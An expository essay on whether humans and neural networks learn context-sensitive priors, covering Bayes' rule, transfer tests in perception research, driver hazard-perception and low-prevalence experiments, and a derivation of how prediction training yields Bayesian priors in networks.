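# Whether AI systems learn context-sensitive priors from experience

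## What is a context-sensitive prior, and how could one tell that a system has one?

People who do dangerous work, such as drivers and pilots, act partly on expectations they have learned from repeated feedback. A driver expects children near a school but not on a freeway, and so interprets the same dim shape at the roadside differently in the two places. Machine learning systems, which are programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules, now do some of the same work, including driving on public roads. Finding out whether they learn comparable expectations requires both experiments and a decision about what would count as evidence, because a system could brake in all the right places without expecting anything.

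In statistics, a prior is the probability a system assigns to something before it receives the evidence at hand. *Inferring Visuomotor Priors for Sensorimotor Learning*, a paper on how perception guides movement, similarly defines it as a statistical distribution over possible states of the world, and distinguishes it from noisy sensory evidence about the current state. A system's prior for pedestrians stepping onto a given road is how often it acts as if they do, which may differ from the base rate, how often they really do. A context-sensitive prior takes different values in different situations. It is usually written p(h | c), the probability of a hypothesis h (a pedestrian is there) given a context c (a residential street).

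### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Two more terms complete the vocabulary. The likelihood is how probable the observed evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis after prior and evidence are combined. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine them, and it is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of something divided by the probability of its absence:

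posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

p(h | e, c) / p(not h | e, c) = [p(h | c) / p(not h | c)] × [p(e | h) / p(e | not h)]

Here e is the evidence, and the likelihood ratio on the right is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose, for illustration, that a blurred shape at the edge of the road is 20 times more likely to appear if a pedestrian is there than if nobody is. On a residential street, the prior probability of a pedestrian is 1 in 50, or odds of 1 to 49. Multiplying by 20 gives posterior odds of 20 to 49, or a probability of about 29%. On a freeway, the prior probability is 1 in 10,000, so the posterior odds are 20 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.2%. Given the same evidence, a pedestrian is roughly 145 times more likely on the residential street than on the freeway.

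For simplicity, the example lets context change only the prior. The likelihood ratio may also change with the road, because a freeway has its own objects that can look like a blurred shape, such as shredded tyres and marker posts. An observer who dismisses the shape on the freeway may have learned that pedestrians are rare there, that debris is common, or both.

Whether to brake depends on the posterior and also on how bad each possible mistake would be. If hitting someone is ten times as bad as a needless emergency stop (again an invented figure, and surely too low), braking is the better choice whenever the posterior odds exceed 1 to 10. That requires evidence with a likelihood ratio above 4.9 on the residential street and above about 1,000 on the freeway. Psychologists call the amount of evidence an observer requires before reporting a target the criterion. People's criteria change with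 how often targets appear. Observers who seldom see a target miss a larger share of the targets that do appear, which is known as the low-prevalence effect.

### How a network learns

Most of the AI systems in question are neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a camera image into an output such as a label or a steering angle. During training, an algorithm measures how wrong the output is, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. If the network has learned how likely a pedestrian is near a school, that expectation is spread across many weights rather than stored in one, so researchers have to infer it from the network's behaviour or internal activity.

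Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a network usually learns to predict data, such as the next word of a text or the missing part of an image. Developers then often train the network further for a particular job. In-context learning happens when a user puts a few examples into the input and the network adapts its next answers to them without any change to its weights. An expectation can therefore shift within one conversation and vanish when the conversation ends.

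Developers have two main methods for training networks to act. In imitation learning, the network trains on recordings of experts and learns to reproduce their actions, such as how hard a human driver braked in each scene. In reinforcement learning, the network acts, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. Both methods directly produce a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions. Neither method requires the policy to contain a separate estimate of how likely anything is.

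### Built-in biases, rules of thumb and habits

Every learner also has an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well. Some of this bias comes from the design. For example, engineers can build a vision network to treat a shape in the left half of an image much like the same shape in the right half, and the network does this before it has seen any pictures. Bayesian writers sometimes call this built-in bias a prior too, which causes confusion. In practice, a learned prior differs because it changes with the training data. If the same design were trained on a city where pedestrians crowd the ring road, a learned expectation about ring roads should change, while the built-in treatment of left and right would stay the same.

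A heuristic is a rule of thumb that uses only part of the available information, such as slowing down wherever parked cars line the kerb. It can work very well without containing any probabilities. A habit is narrower and ties one response to one cue, such as taking your foot off the accelerator at a school sign. Near an ordinary school on an ordinary day, a driver with a well-calibrated prior, one who follows the rule of thumb and one who has the habit may all slow down at the same spot.

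More careful measurement in that one setting helps less than one might hope. Researchers often look for a sideways shift in an observer's response curve. Taking logarithms turns Bayes' rule into a sum, so a change of prior should shift the whole curve without changing its steepness. *Characterizing the Impact of Category Uncertainty on Human Auditory Categorization Behavior* reports this pattern in people who sorted tones into two categories. As one category became more probable, the curves moved along the frequency scale and their slopes stayed consistent. But a change in how bad each error is shifts the curve in the same way. In the braking example, prior odds of 1 to 49 with a collision ten times as bad as a needless stop give a threshold of 4.9, and so do prior odds of 1 to 490 with a collision a hundred times as bad, so no record of when the two drivers braked on that street could distinguish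 them.

This is an instance of a general result in decision theory, the complete class theorem. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* states it as follows: any admissible decision rule is ideal for at least one pairing of a prior with a cost function. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. So one can nearly always describe sensible behaviour as if a prior lay behind it. The description may be useful, but it is so easy to give that it is only weak evidence that the system has a prior.

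### The transfer test

Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, accepted that an observer must perform near-ideally to count as Bayesian, but argued that near-ideal performance in an experiment is weak evidence that the observer is Bayesian. They showed how a process that hardly resembles Bayesian calculation could perform as well. With enough feedback, a learner can fill in a look-up table with a correct entry for each combination of circumstances.

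One proposed test is to change one element of the task and keep the others the same. An observer who holds the prior as a separate item can combine it with the new element before getting any feedback, whereas a system that relies on a look-up table has no entry for the new combination and has to learn one. For a driving system, the experimenter might fog the camera. A shape on the road then carries less information, so the system should rely more on what it expects on that kind of road, by an amount the experimenter can calculate. The experimenter could also change the penalty for braking, or ask the system to state a probability instead of braking.

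Most of the human experiments use a simple game of location. A target hides somewhere along a line, a scatter of dots gives a noisy cue to its position, and feedback over many trials teaches the player where targets tend to be. The ideal guess is a weighted average of the centre of the dots and the centre of the prior, and the weight on the dots is

w = (n / σ²cue) / (n / σ²cue + 1 / σ²prior)

where n is the number of dots and each σ is the spread of the distribution named beside it. Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, used eight dots with spreads of 0.6%, 3% and 6% of the screen width. Against a prior with a spread of 2.5%, the formula puts the ideal weight on the dots at about 0.99, 0.85 and 0.58.

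Kiryakova and colleagues tested something close to a simple context-sensitive prior. The target was an octopus, either white or black. The two colours hid in different regions, and one strayed more widely than the other. Twenty-six people practised with the two tighter scatters of dots for 900 trials. On trials without dots, their guesses spread almost exactly as the true positions did, so they had evidently learned something about both distributions. The researchers then introduced the widest scatter. Players should have trusted it clearly less than the medium one, but the average difference was not statistically reliable. The researchers told a second group, of twelve people, that one octopus tended to stay put while the other moved about. This group did give the widest scatter less weight, though still well above the ideal. Kiryakova and colleagues allow that the expected effect in the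 first group may have been too small to detect. They also describe an earlier, simpler experiment by Sato and Kording, in which only one prior applied at a time and people adjusted immediately without feedback.

A player may misjudge how wide a prior is and still combine it properly with other information. Lin, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Are we really Bayesian?*, therefore scored each person against that person's own estimates. Their transfer score divides the player's actual change in weighting by the change that the player's own apparent prior and cue reliability would imply, so 0 means no transfer and 1 means ideal transfer. When familiar priors and familiar cues were paired in a new way, typical scores in four groups ranged from 0.46 to 0.59. When the cue was new, scores were about 0.85 if its reliability fell between two that players had practised with, and 0.35 to 0.40 if it fell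 outside that range, although the difference was statistically clear only in the larger of two samples. A Bayesian model fitted the data better than either a simple learned mapping or a memory of stored examples. Lin and colleagues suggest that people learn an approximation to the posterior that is good within the range they have practised and poorer outside it. One might expect roughly the same of a neural network, and researchers can test networks more strictly by comparing them with estimators whose ideal answers they can calculate.

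Another test changes the prior and the costs together while keeping the best behaviour the same. Sohn and Jazayeri (2021) ran this test on people in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*. People who keep track of the prior and the costs separately have to update both after the switch and should get briefly worse, while people who act from habit have nothing to relearn. The evidence favoured separate priors and costs when people timed intervals, but not when they reached under rotated visual feedback, so people seem to use both strategies, depending on the task.

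### Knowledge or policy?

Finally, one can change the type of response. Chambers, Fernandes and Kording (2017), in *Policies or Knowledge*, reasoned that if the brain stores a probability distribution as general knowledge, people should use it equally well to guide a movement and to make a perceptual judgement. Participants learned a distribution of positions in a movement task that required them to estimate a location, then did a comparison task in which they chose between two alternatives. The researchers used a model and simulations to work out how wide a prior each set of responses implied. Participants had learned the distribution in the movement task, but their comparisons implied a consistently broader prior, meaning that it influenced their judgements less than it should have. The researchers concluded that such priors are "more like policies than knowledge".

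That wording may be a little too strong, because Chambers and colleagues report incomplete generalisation to the comparison task, whereas a pure habit of movement would not generalise to it at all. Other experiments suggest less generalisation, or more. In *Previous Motor Actions Outweigh Sensory Information in Sensorimotor Statistical Learning*, people learned where a hidden target tended to be by looking towards it or, in another condition, away from it. When the rule switched, their performance fell nearly to a beginner's level, even though they knew that the target's location had not changed. *Perceptual confidence seems blind to prior information* found that people's choices about the tilt of a pattern stayed close to the Bayesian prediction, but the confidence they reported in the same task seemed to ignore the known range of tilts, which should have affected it. By contrast, *A task-invariant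 prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* found that a model with one prior shared between a task about gains and a task about losses fitted people's choices better than a model with a separate prior for each. This comparison of model fits is weaker evidence than a shift observed on the first trials after a change.

The type of response also affects how readily people form two priors. *Concomitant motor responses facilitate the acquisition of multiple prior distributions* summarises a timing experiment by Roach and colleagues. Participants who answered short and long durations with the same keypress at first blended the two into one prior, and needed about a thousand trials to separate them. Participants who pressed a key for one and spoke for the other separated them quickly. Drivers use the same brake pedal on every kind of road, so they seem more like the participants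 who used one keypress.

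## How do human drivers acquire their expectations?

The players in these laboratory games learned within a few hundred trials where a target tends to be. Drivers learn over years on ordinary roads, and most of that learning has happened before researchers study them. Some researchers therefore measure the expectations drivers already have, often by putting something where drivers would not expect it. Others change how often something happens during the experiment and record how people's responses change.

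### Where drivers look

In *What controls attention in natural environments?*, Shinoda, Hayhoe and Shrivastava (2001) had participants drive through a virtual environment where each stop sign was visible only for a limited time, so a driver who was looking elsewhere could miss it. How well participants detected the signs depended heavily on their instructions and on the sign's immediate surroundings. A review by Tatler, Hayhoe and colleagues (2011), *Eye guidance in natural vision*, adds that when people drove an urban route with instructions to look for stop signs, about 45% of their fixations (the brief pauses of the gaze on one spot) fell near intersections. They were more likely to notice a sign there than in the middle of a block.

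Shinoda and colleagues concluded that drivers have to search actively for signs, and that what they have learned about the probabilities of their environment influences how often they search. The eye sees sharply only in a small central area, so a driver's expectations also affect which evidence the driver collects. The worked example with Bayes' rule left this out because the blurred shape was already in view. Drivers are more likely to miss a stop sign in mid-block both because they consider it improbable and because they look at it less.

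It is unclear how much of the stop-sign result is due to expectation, because drivers may look at intersections partly because mistakes there are likely to be serious. The researchers also did not teach the expectation themselves. An experiment on walkers by Jovancevic-Misic and Hayhoe, which Tatler and colleagues also review, gives more direct evidence of learning. The experimenters varied how likely particular pedestrians were to veer onto a collision course with the participant. Within a few encounters, participants were looking sooner and longer at the pedestrians who had veered before, and they looked before the pedestrian veered.

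Drivers can miss an object in plain view because they don't expect it to be there. *Self-explaining roads* (Theeuwes, 2021) describes an experiment in which experienced drivers searched road scenes for a particular object, such as a cyclist, a pedestrian or a traffic sign. The object was sometimes in its usual place and sometimes not, as when a cyclist was on an expressway. Drivers were slower and less accurate when the object was in an unusual place, and often answered that it was absent.

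Räsänen and Summala found something similar in a field study on roads in Finland, Sweden and Denmark, which Theeuwes also describes. Cameras recorded the head movements of unsuspecting drivers approaching a roundabout while a stunt cyclist created controlled conflicts with them. The drivers mostly looked left, where traffic usually comes from, whether or not any was coming. When the cyclist came from the right, many did not turn their heads, and those who did not look right typically failed to give way. That failure makes it likely that they did not see the cyclist, though the missing head movement alone does not prove it.

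When drivers encounter a new road, they assign it to a category, such as motorway or city street, and apply the expectations they have learned for that category. Theeuwes compares this to finding a knife in a stranger's kitchen, where you can use what you learned in other kitchens once you recognise the room as a kitchen. In the notation p(h | c), the context c is the category the driver assigns to the road, which may be wrong. Theeuwes gives the example of a wide four-lane road with smooth asphalt and clear markings but a limit of 80 km/h. Drivers tend to treat it as a motorway and find it hard to keep to the limit.

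Some such grouping is unavoidable, because a single place provides very little information about rare events. Suppose a driver has passed the same farm gate 300 times and no vehicle has ever pulled out. If vehicles pulled out on 1% of passes, the probability of seeing none in 300 passes would be about 5%. So the driver has fairly good grounds for believing that the rate is below 1 in 100, but almost none for choosing between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Pooling experience from every farm gate gives far more data, provided that the gates are alike.

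Drivers' expectations can also depend on a context much narrower than the type of road, such as which way a pedestrian is facing. In three experiments summarised in the Psychonomic Society's *Watch out, driver! More attention paid to pedestrians facing the road*, people responded faster to pedestrians facing the road than to those facing away. The researchers attribute this to earlier experience of which pedestrians are likely to become hazards, though participants again brought this expectation with them to the experiments.

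### How often things appear

In a simulator experiment, Beanland and colleagues (2014) varied only how often drivers met buses and motorcycles. Forty drivers drove a 39 km urban route and pressed a button whenever they saw either. Half of them met 120 motorcycles and six buses, and the other half met 120 buses and six motorcycles. Both kinds of vehicle appeared in the same three positions, so a driver looking in the right places for one was also looking in the right places for the other. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) discuss the experiment as a forerunner of their own work.

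Misses were very rare, since the vehicles stayed in view as the driver approached. Just over half of the drivers noticed every bus and motorcycle, and only one driver missed more than 4% of them. But they noticed each type from farther away when it was common. For motorcycles, the average difference was 51 metres, which gives a driver about three extra seconds at 60 km/h. Drivers also noticed white vehicles much earlier than grey ones, regardless of how common they were.

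Before the main drive, each person drove 7.5 km past 40 vehicles of one type without having to report them. Seeing buses made people somewhat quicker to notice them later, mainly near the start of the main drive, but seeing motorcycles had no measurable effect on how quickly people noticed motorcycles. Exposure alone may be a weaker source of expectations than exposure during a task that requires a response, although one experiment with mixed results is not enough to establish this.

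The same experiment also created an expectation by accident. To reduce simulator sickness, the researchers had set nearly all the traffic lights to green. When one turned red, four of the 40 drivers failed to stop, although all 40 had been told to stop at red lights and these four had been going no faster than the others. Several more braked hard at the last moment. Every driver noticed the second red light, and only one did so too late to stop. The numbers are small, but the results suggest that a short run of green lights can weaken a long-standing habit, and that one unexpected red light can largely restore it.

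### What years of driving change

According to Science Serving Society, people usually learn to control a vehicle quickly and easily, but some of the higher-level skills that affect safety take many years to acquire. Researchers often study these skills with hazard perception tests, in which people watch traffic videos and press a button when they see a hazard developing. *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers* reports that numerous studies have found that young novices respond more slowly than experienced drivers, though some have not, and that slower responses are associated with more crashes.

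*The neural basis of hazard perception differences between novice and experienced drivers* (Gharib, Zare-Sadeghi and colleagues, 2020) compared 15 men who had held a licence for less than six months with 16 men who had driven daily for more than ten years. The men watched 35 clips of about eight seconds each. The novices took 3.58 seconds on average to respond to a hazard and missed 39.67% of the hazards, while the experienced drivers took 1.32 seconds and missed 11.42%.

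The groups also differed in age, with the novices averaging 22 and the experienced drivers 41, so some of the gap could come from age or from whatever leads people to keep driving without a serious accident. The researchers had also told everyone to expect a probable hazard in each clip. Without clips of ordinary driving in which nothing happens, we cannot tell whether the experienced drivers were better at distinguishing hazards from harmless scenes or just more willing to press the button.

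*Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response* cites many studies in which young novices looked at the hazard about as soon as experienced drivers did but took longer to respond. If so, experience helps partly by giving drivers a better idea of what is likely to happen next. A ball rolling into the road is easy to see, but it seems urgent only to a driver who expects a child to follow. In Bayesian terms, the experienced driver may have learned the likelihoods (how often a ball precedes a child) as well as the priors, and reaction times alone do not separate the two.

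### Rare hazards in dashcam videos

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe separately measured how well people recognise hazards and how readily they report them. They recruited licensed drivers aged 20 to 35 from Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom, and showed them 333-millisecond clips of real dashboard camera footage. The hazard clips ended just before the recorded driver visibly reacted, so viewers could not use the car's braking or swerving as a clue. The hazards included animals, pedestrians and vehicles that braked suddenly. After each clip, viewers pressed one key for a hazard or another for no hazard, then saw the word "correct" or "incorrect".

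In the first experiment, 16 people completed two sessions on different days. One session had hazards in 50% of its clips (220 of 440), and the other had them in 4% (20 of 500). People missed 18.2% of hazards when hazards were common and 39.7% when they were rare. The rate of false alarms, meaning reports of a hazard when there was none, was 8.6% when hazards were common and 1.4% when they were rare.

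Signal detection theory, a standard method in the study of perception, separates two possible causes of such a change. It assumes that each clip gives the viewer some amount of evidence for a hazard, and that this amount varies from clip to clip but is higher on average when a hazard is present. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in units of the spread around each. The criterion, written c, is how far the viewer's threshold for reporting a hazard lies from the midpoint between the averages. At c = 0 the viewer has no leaning, and a positive c means a leaning towards "no hazard". Researchers calculate both from the hit rate H (the share of hazards that the viewer reports) and the false-alarm rate F:

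d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. Sensitivity was 2.31 when hazards were common and 2.53 when they were rare, a difference that was not statistically reliable. The criterion rose from 0.24 to 0.99. So people could recognise rare hazards about as well as common ones, but missed more of them because they demanded more evidence.

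The two sessions differed in the number of hazards as well as in their rate, so the researchers also looked at only the first 40 trials of the 50% session, which contained about 20 hazards. The miss rate in those trials was 18.9%, still less than half the miss rate in the 4% session.

Three further experiments, each with 16 new people, varied what happened after each response.

| After each response | Misses, hazards in 4% of clips | Misses, hazards in 50% of clips | Criterion at 4% | Criterion at 50% |
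|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct" or "incorrect" | 39.7% | 18.2% | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| No feedback | 26.6% | 23.6% | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Feedback only after a missed hazard | 25.6% | 16.1% | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Chance to change the answer, then feedback | 34.1% | 18.0% | 0.90 | 0.24 |

Without feedback after each response, the difference between the sessions was no longer statistically reliable, even though the researchers had told participants at the start whether hazards would be "relatively rare" or frequent. Participants also saw their overall accuracy every 60 trials. Being told the base rate apparently changed their responses much less than having individual answers marked right or wrong.

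Feedback that pointed out only the misses had an intermediate effect, which makes sense if people adjust the criterion after errors they hear about. With hazards in 4% of the clips, a person who gets full feedback hears about a number of false alarms, and each one is a reason to report hazards less often. Without those corrections, the criterion stays lower. The last row of the table concerns a different explanation, that people press "no hazard" by reflex after pressing it many times in a row. Most of the effect remained when people had a chance to correct such slips.

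In their fifth experiment, Kosovicheva and colleagues made hazards even rarer. The 32 participants missed 36.6% of hazards when hazards appeared in 10% of clips, and 56.9% when they appeared in 1%. The second figure is less precise because each person saw only five hazards in a 1% session. Half the participants had read a warning that people often miss rare events and had been told to look out for them, but this made no reliable difference.

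In that experiment, people who did the 10% session first changed their criterion by 0.63 between sessions, while those who did the 1% session first changed it by only 0.26. The second group may have carried some of its reluctance to report hazards over to another day. This is only a possibility, because order had no reliable effect on the criterion in the other four experiments.

The experiments show that feedback can teach people how common hazards are in a session. They do not show that people learn a separate rate for each kind of road, since both sessions mixed city streets, highways and rural roads. Studies of where drivers look are still better evidence of that. In those studies the scene supplies the context, but the drivers had done their learning before the experiment began.

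### Are very dangerous hazards an exception?

Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, tested whether people miss even very dangerous hazards more often when they are rare. They combined the earlier results with ratings from 48 other drivers, who had judged how dangerous each clip looked on a scale from 0 to 1, and divided the hazards into four groups by rating. People missed fewer of the more dangerous hazards overall. But with full feedback, rarity raised the miss rate in every group, by 32 percentage points for the least dangerous hazards and 12 points for the most dangerous. Even in the most dangerous group, people missed at least twice as large a share of hazards at 4% prevalence as at 50%.

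The result was weaker when people could correct their answers. The increase for the most dangerous group was then only 6 points, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Some misses of obvious dangers may therefore have been slips of the finger. But Song and Wolfe point out that a driver who hits the wrong pedal may have no time to correct the mistake.

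In their analysis, the effect of rarity shrank without feedback but did not disappear. They estimated how dangerous a clip had to look before a person was as likely to report a hazard as not. Rarity raised this threshold by 0.30 on the rating scale with full feedback and by 0.13 without feedback, and the smaller change was still statistically reliable. People seem to pick up something about rarity from the instructions or from the clips themselves.

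### The best criterion for accuracy and the best for safety

Were the participants in the 4% session making a mistake? The answer depends on what they were trying to achieve, and one can calculate the ideal for each aim. An ideal observer reports a hazard whenever the expected cost of staying silent exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm. If the evidence has the same spread with and without a hazard, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at a distance x from the midpoint is d′ × x. Putting this into Bayes' rule and solving for the point where the two expected costs are equal gives the ideal criterion:

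c* = ln[ ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ] / d′

where p is the proportion of clips with a hazard. At p = 0.5 and equal costs, the logarithm is of 1, so the ideal is 0. At p = 0.04 there are 24 harmless clips for every hazard. With equal costs and d′ = 2.53, the ideal is ln(24) / 2.53, or 1.26. If a miss costs 24 times as much as a false alarm, the two factors cancel and the ideal returns to 0.

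The next table shows the same model applied to a session with 20 hazards and 480 harmless clips. In the last column, each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 24.

| Criterion | Expected misses | Expected false alarms | Total errors | Total cost if a miss counts as 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 49.4 | 51.5 | about 100 |
| 0.99 (the participants' average) | 7.8 | 5.8 | 13.6 | about 190 |
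| 1.26 (ideal for equal costs) | 9.9 | 2.8 | 12.7 | about 240 |
| Never report a hazard | 20 | 0 | 20 | 480 |

The participants were almost as accurate as anyone with their eyesight could be. The most accurate possible observer with the same eyesight would have missed half of the hazards. One with no bias toward or against reporting hazards would have made more errors than someone who never reported any. But if a miss is 24 times as bad as a false alarm, the participants' errors were about twice as bad in total as the unbiased observer's would have been. On a real road, a miss is probably far more than 24 times as bad.

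The participants had little reason to aim for anything except accuracy. The feedback treated misses and false alarms alike, and the researchers paid by the session, so a miss did not reduce anyone's pay. A person can thus learn a roughly correct base rate from such feedback and still adopt a criterion that would be dangerous on the road.

As in the braking example, people can have the same threshold despite different beliefs about how common hazards are and how bad each error is. A criterion of 0.99 is ideal for someone who knows that hazards appear in 4% of clips and thinks a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. It is also ideal for someone who thinks hazards appear in 7.6% of clips and the two errors are equally bad. The 50% session makes the first explanation less plausible, because the criterion of 0.24 there would suit someone who thought a false alarm was 1.7 times as bad as a miss.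 The simplest description is that people moved their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. They moved it by 0.75, while an accurate observer would have moved it by about 1.26.

Kosovicheva and colleagues are cautious about whether real penalties would correct the problem, although decision theory predicts that they should. Earlier research suggests that payoffs shift people's criteria less than prevalence does, and specialists who read medical images still miss rare abnormalities despite the high stakes. The participants in these experiments also weren't driving, and drivers usually see the road for longer than a third of a second. The size of the effect among experienced drivers on familiar roads remains unknown.

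### When does experience produce good intuition?

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether to trust the quick judgements of experienced people. Kahneman, who had studied the errors of intuition, and Klein, who had studied the skill of experts at work, came from opposite sides of this dispute. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had the chance to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that feedback must be immediate and accurate.

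Much of driving meets these conditions. Traffic signs are in standard places, most vehicles keep to their lanes, and a driver who turns the wheel too far finds out at once. Drivers should therefore have good intuitions about such things, and research on where they look suggests that they do.

Rare hazards also follow patterns, such as children appearing more often near schools, but the feedback drivers get makes these patterns difficult to learn. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that drivers generate much of this feedback themselves, through thoughts such as "I did not need to brake", and that the rest can come from events as dramatic as a collision. They expect many mistakes on the road to be false alarms, and feedback about false alarms pushes drivers towards responding less. Feedback on the road is therefore more like the full-feedback condition, which produced the largest rise in misses,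 than the condition in which people were told only about the hazards they had missed.

Near misses could make up for the shortage of collisions, but only for drivers who notice them. The road safety chapter *Human Factors* cites a study that counted about 2,000 conflicts between road users for every crash at urban intersections. The drivers in the roundabout study who never looked right would have learned nothing from a cyclist who braked in time to avoid them. On most days no cyclist comes from the right, so the habit of looking only left saves effort and goes uncorrected.

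Song and Wolfe warn that as safety programmes make hazards rarer, drivers may become more likely to miss the ones that remain. Kosovicheva and colleagues raise the same concern about partly automated cars, in which a person might have to act only when a hazard arises. Such a driver would have few hazards to respond to, and so little recent feedback.

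## Can a neural network acquire a prior, and switch it with the situation?

Drivers get incomplete and sometimes misleading feedback about rare events. A network trained on prediction gets much fuller feedback, because the training data contain the right answer to every prediction. If training works well enough, the network makes the predictions that Bayes' rule prescribes. Its prior then matches how often each kind of situation occurred in the training data, without anyone having to program it in.

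### Why training on prediction produces a prior

Suppose each training sequence comes from a single task, such as tossing a particular coin, and the task varies between sequences. The network's input contains the tosses but doesn't identify the coin. Let P(t) be the share of training sequences that come from task t, and P(x | t) the probability that task t produces the sequence x. The network predicts one toss at a time, and multiplying the probabilities it gave to the tosses that occurred yields q(x), the probability it assigns to the whole sequence.

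The usual penalty in this kind of training is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to what happened. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.11 if the network gave 90% to the outcome that occurred, and 2.30 if it gave 10%. The average penalty over all tasks and sequences is

L = −Σt P(t) Σx P(x | t) log q(x)

Because the network has no access to t, q(x) is the same whichever task produced x. One can therefore add up the tasks first, which gives the overall frequency of each sequence, P(x) = Σt P(t) P(x | t). The average penalty then splits into two parts:

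L = −Σx P(x) log P(x) + Σx P(x) log [P(x) / q(x)]

The first part depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, and it is zero only when q(x) equals P(x) for every sequence that can occur. The lowest possible loss therefore belongs to a network whose probabilities match the overall frequencies. Such a network makes this prediction for the next item:

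P(next | past) = Σt P(t | past) × P(next | t, past)

P(t | past) is proportional to P(t) × P(past | t)

The first line averages the separate tasks' predictions, giving more weight to tasks that fit the past better. The second line is Bayes' rule, and its prior, P(t), is the mix of tasks in the training data.

A network can arrive at this without calculating a posterior. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. Among all the training sequences that begin in a certain way, the tasks appear in the proportions that the posterior gives them, so the network only has to learn what usually comes next after such a beginning.

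### Coins from two sources

Suppose the coins come from two sources. Rates of heads follow a Beta(2,8) distribution, with mean 0.2, for coins from the first source and a Beta(8,2), with mean 0.8, for coins from the second. With a Beta(a,b) prior, the ideal estimate of the probability that the next toss is heads, after h heads in n tosses, is (a + h) / (a + b + n). The prior therefore works like a record of a + b earlier tosses, a of them heads.

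The last column of this table is for a predictor whose input does not include the source, when both sources are equally common.

| Tosses so far | Chance of heads next, first source | Chance of heads next, second source | Chance of heads next, source unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| One head | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Three heads in four | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| One head in four | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.26 |

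After the same three heads in four tosses, the prediction is 0.36 for one source and 0.79 for the other. When the source has no label, the tosses are also evidence of which source produced them. The second source is 7.5 times as likely as the first to produce three heads in four tosses, so the probability that the tosses came from the second source is 88%. The prediction is then 0.88 × 0.79 + 0.12 × 0.36, or 0.74.

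A network could learn this number from the frequencies in its training data. Of 100,000 training sequences, half from each source, about 19,000 have three heads in the first four tosses. Roughly 16,800 of those come from the second source and 2,200 from the first. About 14,000 of the 19,000, or 74%, continue with another head, so predicting a 74% chance of heads gives the lowest average penalty over those sequences.

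A predictor of this kind has a context-sensitive prior even though its input does not identify the context. If the input includes a label, the same derivation applies to each label separately, and the network with the lowest loss uses a different prior for each. Leaving out the label makes little difference over a long sequence. The unlabelled predictor gives every sequence at least half the probability that the correctly labelled one gives it, so its total penalty is higher by at most log 2, the penalty for predicting a single fair toss, however long the sequence. Ortega and colleagues discuss the general limit on the extra penalty, which depends on how common the task was in training. For a source that supplied one training sequence in 1,000, the limit is about the penalty for predicting ten fair tosses, and for a task with a prior of zero there is no limit.

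The derivation describes the best possible network, and a real one may fall short. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives two conditions for matching it: some setting of the weights must be able to produce the ideal predictions, and training must reach that setting. The prior covers only the tasks in the training data, so a network trained on very few coins may just learn those coins. Very unusual sequences barely affect the average penalty, so the network may predict them badly.

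The derivation also covers only outputs, so it doesn't show whether the network stores its prior separately or has something more like a look-up table.

### Tests against known answers

On simple tasks, researchers can calculate the ideal answer and compare a trained network with it. Quax, Bosch and colleagues (2021), in *Population codes of prior knowledge learned through environmental regularities*, trained small networks to sort noisy signals into two classes. Each signal reached the network through 50 simulated nerve cells that fired somewhat at random, and 200 further units turned the cells' activity into a probability for each class. Class 1 made up 25%, 33%, 50%, 67% or 75% of the training signals, depending on the network. The training algorithm was given the correct label after each signal, but not how common each class was.

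The networks' outputs matched the posterior that uses the true class frequencies, not the one that treats the classes as equally common. Because the networks output probabilities, this comparison is more direct than in the hazard experiments with drivers, where the researchers had to work back from button presses, which also depend on the criterion. The networks were also less accurate on the rarer class than a network trained on equal numbers of each class, much as drivers missed more hazards when hazards were rare.

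Quax and colleagues then trained a single network on two mixes, with a cue that showed which one applied. Class 1 had a probability of 25% under one cue and 75% under the other. For a signal that fits both classes equally well, the ideal output therefore equals the probability set by the cue. The network followed the ideal under both cues, having learned from labelled examples alone. This is about the simplest possible case of p(h | c).

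The researchers also examined how the cue worked. It could act on each hidden unit by multiplying the unit's response or by shifting its baseline. Turning off the baseline route almost eliminated the cue's effect on accuracy, while turning off the multiplying route reduced it only slightly. This result fits the logarithmic form of Bayes' rule, in which a change of prior only adds a constant. It is better evidence of a separate prior than matching behaviour would be, though the researchers had built both routes into the design. The experiment also used the same six levels of signal quality throughout, so it did not test transfer.

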